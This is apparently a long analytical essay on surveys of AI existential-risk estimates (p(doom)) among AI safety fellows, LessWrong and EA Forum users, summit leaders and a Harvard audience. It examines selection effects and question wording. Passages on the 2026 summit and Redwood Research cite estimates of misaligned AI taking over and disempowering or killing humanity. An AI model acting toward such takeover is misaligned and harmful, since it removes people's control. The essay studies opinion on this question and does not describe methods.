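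People do not always overestimate how pessimistic their field is. In 2021, most of the forum readers who tried to predict Bensinger's results underestimated the probabilities of disaster that respondents gave. AE Studio's respondents were guessing about timelines in 2024, so the results don't conflict, but neither group reliably predicted the views of its own field. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* also reports that people its organisers spoke to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands.

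### Do views change with experience?

Berg and colleagues published no breakdown by years in the field of the answers about timelines, progress or a pause. They say that stricter rules about whom to include made no statistical difference to their key results, but this does not show whether newcomers and veterans answered differently. Anyone could check, because AE Studio put the anonymised answers and its analysis code in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, and built a tool for filtering respondents. The team has already used the length of respondents' alignment experience to answer a reader's question about the ratio of men to women.

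Another reader came closest to a split by seniority, using the tool to compare people who had published a paper with those who hadn't. About 55% of the published researchers supported a pause, compared with about 75% of the others. If the two groups were equal in size, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But the reader had looked through many of the survey's questions before picking this one, so a chance finding is more likely than that figure suggests.

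If the gap is real, less experienced people were more supportive of a pause. They may have been more worried, or less likely to have work on the newest AI systems that a pause could disrupt. Established researchers may also have thought harder about whether governments could enforce a pause.

AE Studio compared newer and longer-standing effective altruists using several cut-offs, including one year and two years in the movement. At every cut-off, the two groups gave statistically indistinguishable ratings of how promising work on AI risk was. A sample of 250 can miss a modest difference, and a person can think the risk is high and still rate work on it as unpromising.

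The 2022 AI Impacts data show the opposite pattern for AI researchers in general. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* splits those data by career length and reports that researchers with five years of experience or less were more likely than their seniors to give at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome from high-level machine intelligence. Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student who had talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety, also found the less experienced ones more sympathetic.

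Grace and colleagues, by contrast, found that seniority had little effect in 2023. The two results may differ because of the year or the statistical method, and the 2022 analysis came with a warning that nobody had examined it rigorously. Oddly, academics in the 2022 analysis were more worried than people in industry about extinction from AI in general, but less worried about extinction through loss of control. Different small groups answered the two questions, so some of the subgroup differences are probably noise.

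If junior researchers really are more worried, newcomers to safety would tend to start above the average for AI researchers simply because most are young. It is therefore fairer to compare a fellowship cohort with AI Impacts respondents in the first years of their careers than with all respondents.

### What fellowships and courses publish

Fellowship cohorts should be the best place to study newcomers, because fellows start on a known date and the organisers can reach them all. MATS accepts about 120 fellows at a time to work with about 100 mentors. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed its alumni and received 123 responses from people in cohorts 1.0 to 8.1. The published results cover employers, publications, funding and how the programme had helped, but include no estimate of AI risk. In every cohort from 4.0 on, at least 83% of respondents reported working for an AI safety organisation.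 Respondents most often credited the programme with improving their research skills (32 people) and strengthening their CVs (30).

MATS warns that responding was voluntary and that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. This would also bias answers to a question about risk, since fellows who concluded that the danger was small may have left the field and ignored the survey.

In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, reported in *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme. Organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, surveyed 61 people, and for most the next step was looking for a job, internship or fellowship. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated from a summer course run by the nonprofit Center for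 AI Safety, and that the organisers planned follow-up surveys to measure its longer-run effects.

Programmes have good reason to track careers, since their funders want to know whether fellows go on to do useful work, and it is easier to check where people work than what they believe. But two fellows who take jobs at a safety organisation may disagree completely about whether humanity is likely to survive.

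The team behind Alignment Jam, a series of short research events, surveyed participants' attitudes to AI safety before and after its first two events. It also ran a survey about p(doom) and asked 70 people which arguments had persuaded them to take AI risk seriously. In a forum discussion, a team member offered to share anonymised results privately with anyone interested. Published averages from the before-and-after survey would show whether a single event changes attitudes, though participants choose to attend, and those who dislike an event may not fill in the second form.

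The few ERA fellows in Field's survey gave no probabilities, and the remaining evidence about fellows' views is anecdotal. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed that half of the people finishing MATS could not really say why AI might be an existential risk. A participant in MATS cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 thought this was partly true, and recalled that most fellows in both cohorts were very concerned about AI but few were deeply alarmed. The participant also ran a poll during cohort 8.0 about Yudkowsky and Soares's forthcoming book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A "significant minority" seemed to have preordered it, but the participant gave no count.

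Buying a book shows interest in its argument but not necessarily agreement. Still, the poll suggests that many fellows in 2025 were not devoted readers of Yudkowsky, and the participant thought that safety researchers in general were reading him and Christiano less than before. This weakens the idea that fellows learn pessimism directly from the founders' writings. They may still be deferring to others, since a person can pick up an estimate in conversation without being able to explain it. Habryka's complaint, if accurate, describes people in that position.

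MATS has also asked mentors to rate fellows' "value alignment", roughly their commitment to reducing the risk. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows got at least 6. A 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated but might switch focus if the work became too inconvenient. The ratings don't measure p(doom), since a fellow who puts it at 5% could score 10, and one who puts it at 90% could score 4 if despair or a better salary tempted them away.

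### How MATS chooses its fellows

Even a good poll of fellows would describe people whom MATS had selected partly for their opinions. Applicants to cohort 10.0, which ran in summer 2026, ranked AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the mentors' choices for 2,199 applicants. Mentors listed 15.1% of applicants with scores in the top fifth as preferred candidates, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

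The overall link is modest. In a randomly chosen pair of applicants, one listed by mentors and one not, the listed applicant has the higher score about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no link. MATS thinks most of the effect comes from the early stages, when low scorers tend to drop out. But the figure was still 61% among finalists on the main research track, so mentors themselves seem to favour high scorers too, perhaps because strong applicants have read more about the field.

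The score measures whether an applicant ranks risks in the same order as MATS, not how probable the applicant thinks they are, so someone could match the order perfectly and think every risk unlikely. But if people who rank risks as MATS does also tend to have higher estimates, a cohort would look more worried than the applicant pool before the programme began. One MATS analysis mentions an internal memo in favour of stricter filtering of this kind, which would strengthen the effect.

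Selection may also have changed. One person in the discussion of cohort 8.0 speculated that MATS used to pick people for their interest in what was then a niche field and now picks them for coding skill. If so, a fall in p(doom) between early and recent cohorts could come entirely from changes in who was admitted.

### What one added question would make possible

MATS could measure changes in scholars' catastrophe estimates with a method it has already used. At the start and end of one cohort's research phase, it asked scholars to rate their understanding of the main approaches to alignment. The average rating rose by 1.75 points on a 10-point scale, and scholars could not see their earlier answers the second time. Answering a p(doom) question in both questionnaires would take each scholar about a minute.

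AI Impacts' question about loss of control would be a good choice, because AI researchers and Conjecture's staff have already answered it. Organisers could then see how newcomers' estimates compare with the wider field's median of about 10% on the first day, and whether they move toward or away from it by the last. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average change among 120 fellows would have a standard error of

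20 / √120 ≈ 1.8 points

An average shift of about five points would therefore usually be detectable. Combining two or three cohorts could reveal smaller shifts, or differences between fellows who entered the field through machine learning and those who entered through the rationalist community.

A rise in fellows' estimates during the programme wouldn't show that the programme caused it, since a new AI model or a frightening news story could raise everybody's estimate in the same three months. MATS is unusually well placed to check, because it turns away more than 2,000 applicants in a round. It could ask people who narrowly missed a place the same question and compare their change with the fellows'. The effects of influences both groups shared, such as the news, would largely cancel out.

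The mentors could also give estimates. If fellows' estimates rise when their mentor gives 60% and fall when their mentor gives 10%, that would be much better evidence of personal influence than a comparison with Yudkowsky, whom most fellows have never met. Fellows could also guess their cohort's median, as AE Studio's respondents guessed the community's views. This would show whether the fellows who guess too high are the ones whose own estimates rise.

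Fellowship organisers should ask for catastrophe estimates only after they have made their offers, because applicants would have a reason to write whatever number they think the programme wants. Organisers should also keep the answers from mentors, who write the references that fellows need for their next job.

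## Open polls of the online community: the LessWrong census and forum polls

Many people read LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum before they join an AI safety fellowship or organisation. Conjecture advertised its first jobs on LessWrong, and AE Studio found nearly all its survey respondents there. Polls of these sites' users therefore give some idea of what newcomers believed before they entered the field, but only a rough one, since most users never work on AI safety.

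### Who takes the LessWrong census

The blogger Scott Alexander started the LessWrong census, which users have run on and off since 2009. It had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 61 in 2020. Screwtape, a pseudonymous organiser of rationalist meetups who does not work for the site, has run it since 2022. Screwtape's *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) invited anyone who identified as a LessWronger, including people who read related blogs but rarely visit the site. It drew 558 responses, three times as many as the year before. About three-quarters of respondents found the link on LessWrong, and most of the others came from Discord groups or a podcast.

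Few respondents were safety researchers. About 16% (82 people) worked or studied in AI, a category that includes ordinary machine learning. Another 35% worked or studied in practical computing, and a quarter of all respondents were students. The median age was 29.

Their links to Yudkowsky were much stronger. The largest group, 28.5%, had found LessWrong through his fan fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The share was 21.5% among people who had been in the community for five years or less and about 38% among the rest, so the novel seems to be becoming a less common route into the community. About 59% of respondents had read at least half of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and only 9% had read none.

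If Yudkowsky's writing makes people more worried about AI, it may do so years before they apply for a fellowship. Someone who read the novel at sixteen and joined a fellowship at twenty-four could arrive with a high estimate that didn't change during the programme. Organisers who surveyed fellows only on the first and last days would see no effect, even if Yudkowsky had been the main influence on those fellows.

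### A question about survival

The census question closest to p(doom) appeared under the heading "P(Global catastrophic risk)". Screwtape asked for the probability that humanity "will make it to 2100 without any catastrophe" that wipes out more than 90% of people. A high answer is therefore optimistic, although the heading suggests the opposite.

The median respondent in 2023 gave a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which implies a 35% chance of catastrophe. Anyone who read only the heading and the number would mistake the 65% for the probability of catastrophe. Subtracting each year's published figure from 100% gives that probability, assuming that Screwtape used the same wording in both years.

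| Edition | Answers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 161 | 12% | 30% | 70% | 41% |
| 2023 | 493 | 20% | 35% | 70% | 42% |

The 2022 figures come from *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape's write-up of that edition, which had 186 respondents. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two editions, but the small rise in the mean could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

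Some respondents probably answered backwards. One reader warned that people who skimmed the question might do so, and Screwtape reversed the heading while the 2023 census was still open. Suppose that 20% of respondents had made this mistake and that their real views matched everyone else's. If *m* is the true mean probability of survival, then

0.8*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*) = 0.576

which gives *m* ≈ 0.63. The mean probability of catastrophe would be 37%, not 42%. The effect on the upper quartile could be much larger. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and types "10" looks like someone who thinks there is a 90% chance, so the high answers are the least trustworthy.

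The question also covers every cause of mass death, including nuclear war and pandemics. Of the 18 probability questions whose results Screwtape reported for 2023, none asked about an AI catastrophe. Two were about AI, one on the release of GPT-5 and the other on whether language models would stop making things up. If everyone read the all-causes question correctly, the median probability of AI killing more than 90% of humanity by 2100 can't have been above 35%, because each person's estimate for AI can't be higher than their estimate for all causes.

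A rough conversion is possible. Ord's one in ten for AI was part of a total of about one in six for all causes, so AI accounted for 60% of his total. If the typical LessWrong respondent divided the risk in the same way, the share due to AI would be

0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21

LessWrong users' p(doom) could be higher than this, because they may well attribute a larger share of the risk to AI than Ord did, and because the census question leaves out catastrophes after 2100 and futures in which AI takes control without killing most people. The conversion still suggests that many people who have never worked in AI safety hold estimates within the 10% to 30% range that safety researchers gave in 2020 and 2021. Newcomers from this group could therefore already have estimates similar to those of established researchers when they enter the field.

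LessWrong respondents were more pessimistic than AI researchers, probably by more than question wording can explain. Using AI Impacts' data, Grace (2023) reported that the share of machine learning researchers who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. In the 2023 LessWrong census, between a quarter and a half of respondents gave catastrophe at least a 50% chance. People who answered the question backward or feared nuclear war would account for some of these respondents, but probably not most.

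Screwtape changed the question in 2024. He first asked for the probability that humanity would *not* reach 2100 without such a catastrophe, but after a reader complained about the double negative, he asked directly for the probability of a catastrophe. Readers must therefore subtract answers from earlier censuses from 100% before comparing them with later ones. For the next edition, he copied the 2024 question set with some changes and set aside space for 15 probability questions, according to *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025). That edition, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), was due to close in early January 2026.

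### First-time respondents and real newcomers

In 2023, 65% of respondents said they had not taken an earlier census, but most of them were not new to the community. The median respondent had been in the community for five years, and only about a quarter had been there for two years or less. Similarly, 72% of respondents to the previous edition were taking the census for the first time, but only 11% had found the community within the past year. So few people took the census in 2020 and 2022 that almost anyone who discovered LessWrong after 2016 was likely to be a first-time respondent in 2023.

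Years in the community are a better measure, but Screwtape's write-up does not break down the catastrophe answers by years in the community, first-time participation, or work in AI. Anyone could do this for 2023, because he published the individual answers after removing people who opted out and details that might identify respondents. About 120 of the 493 people who answered the catastrophe question had probably been in the community for two years or less. Because the answers vary so widely, comparing this group with the rest would usually detect a gap of ten points but could easily miss one of five.

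The most useful comparison would be between people who had been in the community for similar lengths of time but had read different amounts of the Sequences. If those who had read more gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, that would be weak evidence for Yudkowsky's influence, because people who agree with an author tend to read more of his work and the question isn't specific to AI.

A reader of Grace's post tried a similar check on AI Impacts' 2022 data and found no clear correlation between p(doom) and years spent in a research area. Another analysis of the same data had found junior researchers more likely to give at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These findings could both be right. If a few very high answers dominate the averages, a difference in how many people answer 5% or more may barely change them.

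### The early 2023 poll and what karma measures

In March 2023, another reader of Grace's post wanted a poll of LessWrong users. He expected them to be more pessimistic than machine learning researchers, and expected pessimism to increase with karma. Someone replied that an informal poll had already produced an average of about 50%, and linked to a thread in which users had predicted how various factors would affect the risk.

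A reader then looked at who had voted. Most had little karma, and the three well-known users he named disagreed widely:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, gave 80–90%, though he thought that about $1 trillion of funding could greatly reduce the danger.
- A user called Tailcalled gave 50–60%.
- Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, gave 0–10%.

The midpoints of their ranges are 85%, 55% and 5%, which average 48%, almost the same as the average for the whole poll, although Kokotajlo and Pope agree on very little. A newcomer told only that the poll averaged about 50% would not learn of this disagreement.

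Three people are far too few to show whether pessimism rises with karma. Even a strong link in a larger sample would be hard to interpret, because people earn karma by writing posts and comments, which many experienced people rarely do. In the 2023 census, median time in the community was five years, but median karma was only 20. A quarter of respondents had no karma and a quarter had at least 300. The mean was about 935 because a few prolific writers had very high totals. About 65% had never written a post.

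Low karma therefore doesn't mean that someone is new. A low score could belong to a student who joined last week, a person who has read the site since 2010 without commenting, or a senior researcher who publishes only in journals. High karma is more informative because it usually takes a long time to earn, so few people with thousands of points are new to LessWrong. But some of them earned their points by writing about psychology or economics, and may have thought about AI risk for less time than a fellow with no account.

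The community may also reward pessimism with karma. On LessWrong, users with high karma have stronger votes, so established users have more say in who gains standing. Pope's presence in the poll shows that a person can become well known there while disagreeing with Yudkowsky, but one example can't show how much harder the disagreement makes it.

The poll's votes were public, since the reader could look up who cast them. This may have led some people to give answers that fit their reputations and kept others from voting. Census respondents had less reason to worry, because Screwtape kept their individual answers confidential if they asked. The census is the better source for ordinary users' views in that respect, but only the poll asked about AI.

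### The Effective Altruism Forum and the EA Survey

Polls on the Effective Altruism Forum can attract very few people. In one end-of-year poll, the organiser listed possible futures and asked users for the mildest one they would still call doom. The list ran from mass suffering, through human extinction, to a future in which every group is much better off but inequality is greater. In several of the futures in between, AI takes control, sometimes without any deaths.

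About 80% of the 21 respondents did not consider a loss of human control to be doom. Twelve people then estimated the chance of mass loss of life if someone builds AGI, with a median of 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass deaths was also 15%, but only five to seven people answered that question. Since the typical respondent did not count disempowerment as doom, the organiser took the median p(doom) to be 15%. The figure would be higher under the definition of existential catastrophe that includes a permanent loss of control.

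The choice of definition made an even bigger difference to one respondent than it did to Christiano. This person gave a 15% chance of mass deaths and a 60% chance of disempowerment without them. The same beliefs therefore imply a p(doom) of 15% on the narrow definition and

15% + 60% = 75%

on the broad one.

One commenter objected to the list, arguing that most of the middle scenarios were unstable because people who have no power and stand in the way of those who do "just end up dead". He put almost all the probability on the two ends, a view he associated with MIRI. The organiser replied that some people, including Christiano, expect AI systems to care enough about humans to let most of them live. Agreeing with MIRI can therefore change how someone understands the options as well as the number they choose.

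The forum had about 4,500 logged-in users a month in the year to September 2023, according to Sarah, a member of the team that runs it, so the poll's twelve answers amount to about one for every 375 users. The organiser also referred LessWrong users to the poll after a few days, so some respondents may have come from there. Two or three more respondents could easily have moved the median by ten points.

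Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveys the effective altruism movement on a much larger scale. The planned reports in its *EA Survey 2024* cover demographics, how people get involved, cause prioritisation, information about the community and geography, but not the probability of an AI catastrophe. Cause prioritisation is the closest topic, but someone who puts the risk at 3% may still rank AI first because few people work on it. Highly engaged members' preference for causes that affect the long-term future is therefore weak evidence that they have a higher p(doom).

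## The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only event for people who work on existential risk, so its attendee survey, unlike a forum poll, was not open to everyone. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that runs conferences for the effective altruism movement, holds the summit. The organisers describe the 2026 attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety communities. They surveyed attendees in February 2026, before the event, and published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication. These answers are the most recent evidence of what established people in the field believe.

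### What the attendees answered

The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

Those nine people explain most of the gap between the mean and the median. Their average must be between 70% and 95%, so the average of the other 50 must be between

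(59 × 34.1 − 9 × 95) / 50 ≈ 23%

and

(59 × 34.1 − 9 × 70) / 50 ≈ 28%

Some respondents commented that they had interpreted "permanent human disempowerment" in their own way. One did not count a future without humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even today.

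The distinction can matter a great deal. In the discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time:

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

Shlegeris's estimate is therefore about 35% for disempowerment, if takeover counts as disempowerment, and about 9% for extinction through takeover. The organisers did not ask about the two outcomes separately, so the results don't show how much of the 25% median reflects extinction.

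### Between the founders and AI researchers

The attendees' median estimate is higher than that of AI researchers in general and much lower than Soares's. The estimates are answers to different questions, so the wording could account for some of the differences.

| Who and when | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
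| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Any | About 2120 | About 17% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LessWrong users, 2023 | Death of more than 90% of people | Any | 2100 | Median 35%, mean 42% |
| Soares, 2021 | Disempowerment by power-seeking AI | AI | 2070 | 77% |

The comparison with Soares is the most reliable. The summit question covered more causes and thirty more years than his estimate did, so his answer to it would have been at least 77%. The typical attendee's estimate was at least 52 points lower, and at most nine of the 59 gave estimates close to his. Yudkowsky's public estimates are even higher than Soares's.

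Ord, another of the field's early figures, gave an estimate below the attendees' median. His figure of one in six covers a longer period than the summit question and every kind of existential catastrophe, so his answer to that question would probably have been no higher than 17%.

Comparing the attendees with AI researchers is harder. The summit question covered any cause of losing human control, including nuclear war and pandemics, which should raise the answers. One respondent said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The 2100 deadline should lower the answers, but probably not by much, because every attendee thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2045. On balance, the wording probably makes the attendees look more worried about AI than they were.

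If the attendees had attributed 60% of the risk to AI, as Ord did, their median for AI alone would be 15%. That is probably too low for people who mostly came to talk about AI, so the true figure is more likely between 15% and 25%. The gap between attendees and AI researchers would then be 5 to 15 points. The groups differ more clearly in how many gave high answers. About a quarter of AI researchers gave 25% or more in 2024, compared with at least half of the summit respondents.

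The LessWrong census had flaws and also counted disasters from which humanity could recover. Even allowing for this, there is no sign that the leaders were more pessimistic than the site's ordinary users. A newcomer from LessWrong who came to agree with the typical leader surveyed might lower their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Short timelines and high estimates

The organisers also asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. About 22% of respondents expected it by 2030 and 73% by 2035, and several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had excluded physical work.

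Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the link was weak. The correlation between AGI date and risk estimate was −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. An AGI date one standard deviation earlier than average predicts a risk estimate about six percentage points higher. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance in roughly one in twenty samples of 59 people.

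This makes it less likely that short timelines explain why Conjecture's staff were so worried in 2023. The summit attendees expected AGI at about the same time and had three fewer years to prepare, yet their median estimate was 25%, compared with 70% for loss of control at Conjecture.

The link between timelines and catastrophe estimates could be stronger in a more varied group. Half of the attendees gave dates between 2031 and 2036, and a correlation tends to be weak when people give similar answers to one of the two questions. AI researchers' dates are spread over many decades, so timelines could still explain some of the difference between their catastrophe estimates and those of safety researchers.

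Attendees' priorities for the community also varied with their timelines. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), attendees rated work on takeover by misaligned AI at −0.14 on average. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more of this work, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more of it.

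The question was about changes to current spending, so these ratings don't show that attendees thought a takeover by misaligned AI was unlikely. But a group that accepted all of Yudkowsky's view would probably not have leaned towards spending less on preventing one.

### The dispute over the sample

Several people who discussed the survey doubted that its results represented the views of the field's leaders. One commenter argued that the organisers had invited people partly for holding the views common at Constellation and Trajan House, offices in Berkeley and Oxford that many AI safety and effective altruist groups have shared. He guessed that people in this cluster do about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

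He also objected to the reading list. Attendees wrote memos for one another before the summit, and some widely read ones by high-status people argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. In his view, the organisers invited people who already leaned towards certain ideas, told them to read memos promoting those ideas, polled them, and presented the result as agreement among leaders.

One of the organisers conceded that the first point was fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser also agreed that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading them. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start and soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of aligned AI did very well in the voting, while some of the highlighted memos did less well.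 The organiser thought that many attendees had settled views before the event and had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, but did not have full data on this. The organiser saw the leaders' wide disagreement as the overall lesson.

The memos are a bigger problem for the questions about priorities than for the question about probability. A memo urging more work on human takeover could easily lead a reader to tick "more" for that topic a few days later, but its effect on the reader's estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment is less obvious.

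The invitations affect both kinds of question. Suppose that the commenter's 30% is right and the attendees' mean of 34% is typical of that part of the field. If the other 70% averaged 10%, the mean for the whole field would be

0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 10 ≈ 17%

and if they averaged 60%, it would be

0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 60 ≈ 52%

A second commenter listed groups outside the cluster, including MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. More people from MIRI would have raised the average, and more academics would probably have lowered it. A third commenter pointed out that people who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. People who think AGI is far away also have less reason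 to become AI safety leaders, which would make the group's timelines look short.

The second commenter was more concerned with seniority than with which groups were present. In their view, only a few people in each group are real thought leaders, and averaging over such a large gathering mixes their views with those of much less influential people. They suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky and Habryka for MIRI, and expected the summit to get a middling score.

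CEA's description of an earlier summit gives this objection some support. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) announced an event for about 160 people, including some, such as grantmakers, who worked on existential risk only indirectly. A committee of eight chose some of the guests, and the organisers asked about 25 other people to recommend less well-known contacts. They stressed that they were not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. CEA may have chosen its 2026 guests differently, and one person in the discussion described the 2026 event as only for leaders.

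The published results are not broken down by role or years of experience, so the overall mean could hide a large difference between senior and newer respondents. If 20 of the 59 respondents were senior figures whose estimates averaged 20%, the other 39 would have had to average about 41% to produce the same overall mean. It is just as possible that the senior figures gave the higher estimates.

It is also unclear how many attendees did not answer or refused to have their answers published. The organisers acknowledge that publishing only the answers of those who agreed adds a further bias. Non-response can be high even among people close to the field. Rethink Priorities ran its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* in late 2022, and 107 of the 229 people it approached (47%) replied.

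### Change over time

The summit survey can't show whether leaders had become more or less worried, because CEA does not appear to have published risk estimates from the 2023 summit. The organisers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts and summarised 19 responses, but the survey focused on the field's need for talent and infrastructure and its relationship with effective altruism.

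The attendees' 25% lies between the medians of the 2020 and 2021 researcher surveys (10% and 30%), which covered only AI and had no deadline. Those two medians differ by more than any trend that could be inferred from the 2026 result.

Interviews from the intervening years add detail about what established people thought but provide no comparable number. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer funded by the nonprofit FAR AI spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They included Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others, so their answers are independent impressions. The summit organisers gave no such instruction, so the summit figures may mix independent impressions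 with all-things-considered views.

The interviewer discussed the probability of catastrophe with only some of the 17 interviewees, and changed the wording of the questions during the project. Many had little confidence in their estimates or thought the question was unhelpful. An average of the estimates would therefore mean little, even if the interviewer had chosen people at random instead of looking for a range of opinions and backgrounds.

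Their accounts of how a catastrophe might happen are more useful. Seven of them accepted to some degree the story that misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, a collapse of trust in institutions or a gradual loss of human control. The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard view. But although the interviewer had approached some MIRI staff, nobody from MIRI took part, so the people most likely to defend that view were missing.

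One reader complained that most interviewees came from AI companies, Open Philanthropy and organisations close to it, and considered this group more optimistic than MIRI or Conjecture. Another replied that "representative" could mean at least three things: a random sample of everyone who has done any safety work, a sample weighted by influence, or one weighted by whose judgement the reader respects. The argument about the summit has the same ambiguity. The sample weighted by influence is the better choice for learning whom newcomers are likely to listen to, but neither CEA nor the interviewer tried to measure influence.

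When asked about the safety movement's mistakes, interviewees often cited too much reliance on theoretical arguments, insularity and too little independent thought. Many also criticised MIRI. Established people outside MIRI were thus well aware of the risk of deference, and few seem to have treated the founders as authorities.

One interviewee, Nora Belrose, ran interpretability research at EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy had once led. She put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and was more concerned about AI locking in extreme inequality, which she put at about 5%. Leahy's estimate was above 90%, so entering the field through EleutherAI would not alone have determined a newcomer's views.

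## Estimates before and after exposure to an argument: a Harvard event and a forecasting experiment

Two studies asked the same people to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe before and after exposing them to arguments about it, so their data can be used to measure how much each person's estimate changed. Most surveys compare different people at one moment, and the Clarke, Carlier and Schuett survey relied on researchers' memories of their earlier views. One of the two studies lasted an evening and the other eight weeks, and neither set out to recruit people who were starting work in AI safety.

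### An evening with Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin had gathered objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

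In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event. Of about 180 people who attended, 129 completed the first survey, 113 completed the second, and 89 could be matched across both. The organisers had publicised the evening mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the Harvard Book Store's mailing list, so the audience were people who saw the notice and wanted to hear about a book with that title.

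Most of the 89 respondents were almost certainly not safety researchers. Twenty-two worked outside both academia and science, 13 were retired, and 25 were students, academics or university staff. They were not asked whether they worked on AI, but only ten rated their knowledge of the arguments for existential risk as "expert level". However, 73 said they had already heard or read at least a moderate amount about those arguments.

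Kestin and Soares adapted their question from AI Impacts' general question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption should raise the estimate of anyone who expects governments to restrain the companies. Attendees also chose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number, and five of the ranges lay above 20%. These options may have made high answers look normal, much as the long list of tiny probabilities in the 2020 researcher survey may have made low answers look normal.

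### How far the audience moved

The median attendee chose the range from 40% to 60% before the talk and the range from 60% to 80% afterwards. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range.

The median exaggerates the change because the ranges were so wide that it could only stay the same or jump, and it jumped by one range. The mean, also calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The number of people who gave 40% or more rose from 51 to 58, and 31 people were still below 40% after hearing Soares. His own estimate in 2021 was 77% for a narrower question with a deadline, so the average attendee moved at most about a quarter of the way to his view.

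Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The direction of change depended on how much they had already heard.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
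| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 points |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject and raised their estimate.)

The groups arrived with similar estimates. By the end of the evening, the people who had known least were the most worried, and familiarity had a modest negative correlation (−0.25) with risk estimates. Because this gap opened during the event, a survey taken only afterward might have wrongly suggested that learning more about AI risk makes people calmer.

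The drop among the experts comes from two people who each moved down by about one range, so it could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with objections like the one about language models. That's a reasonable guess, but nobody asked the two experts why they lowered their estimates.

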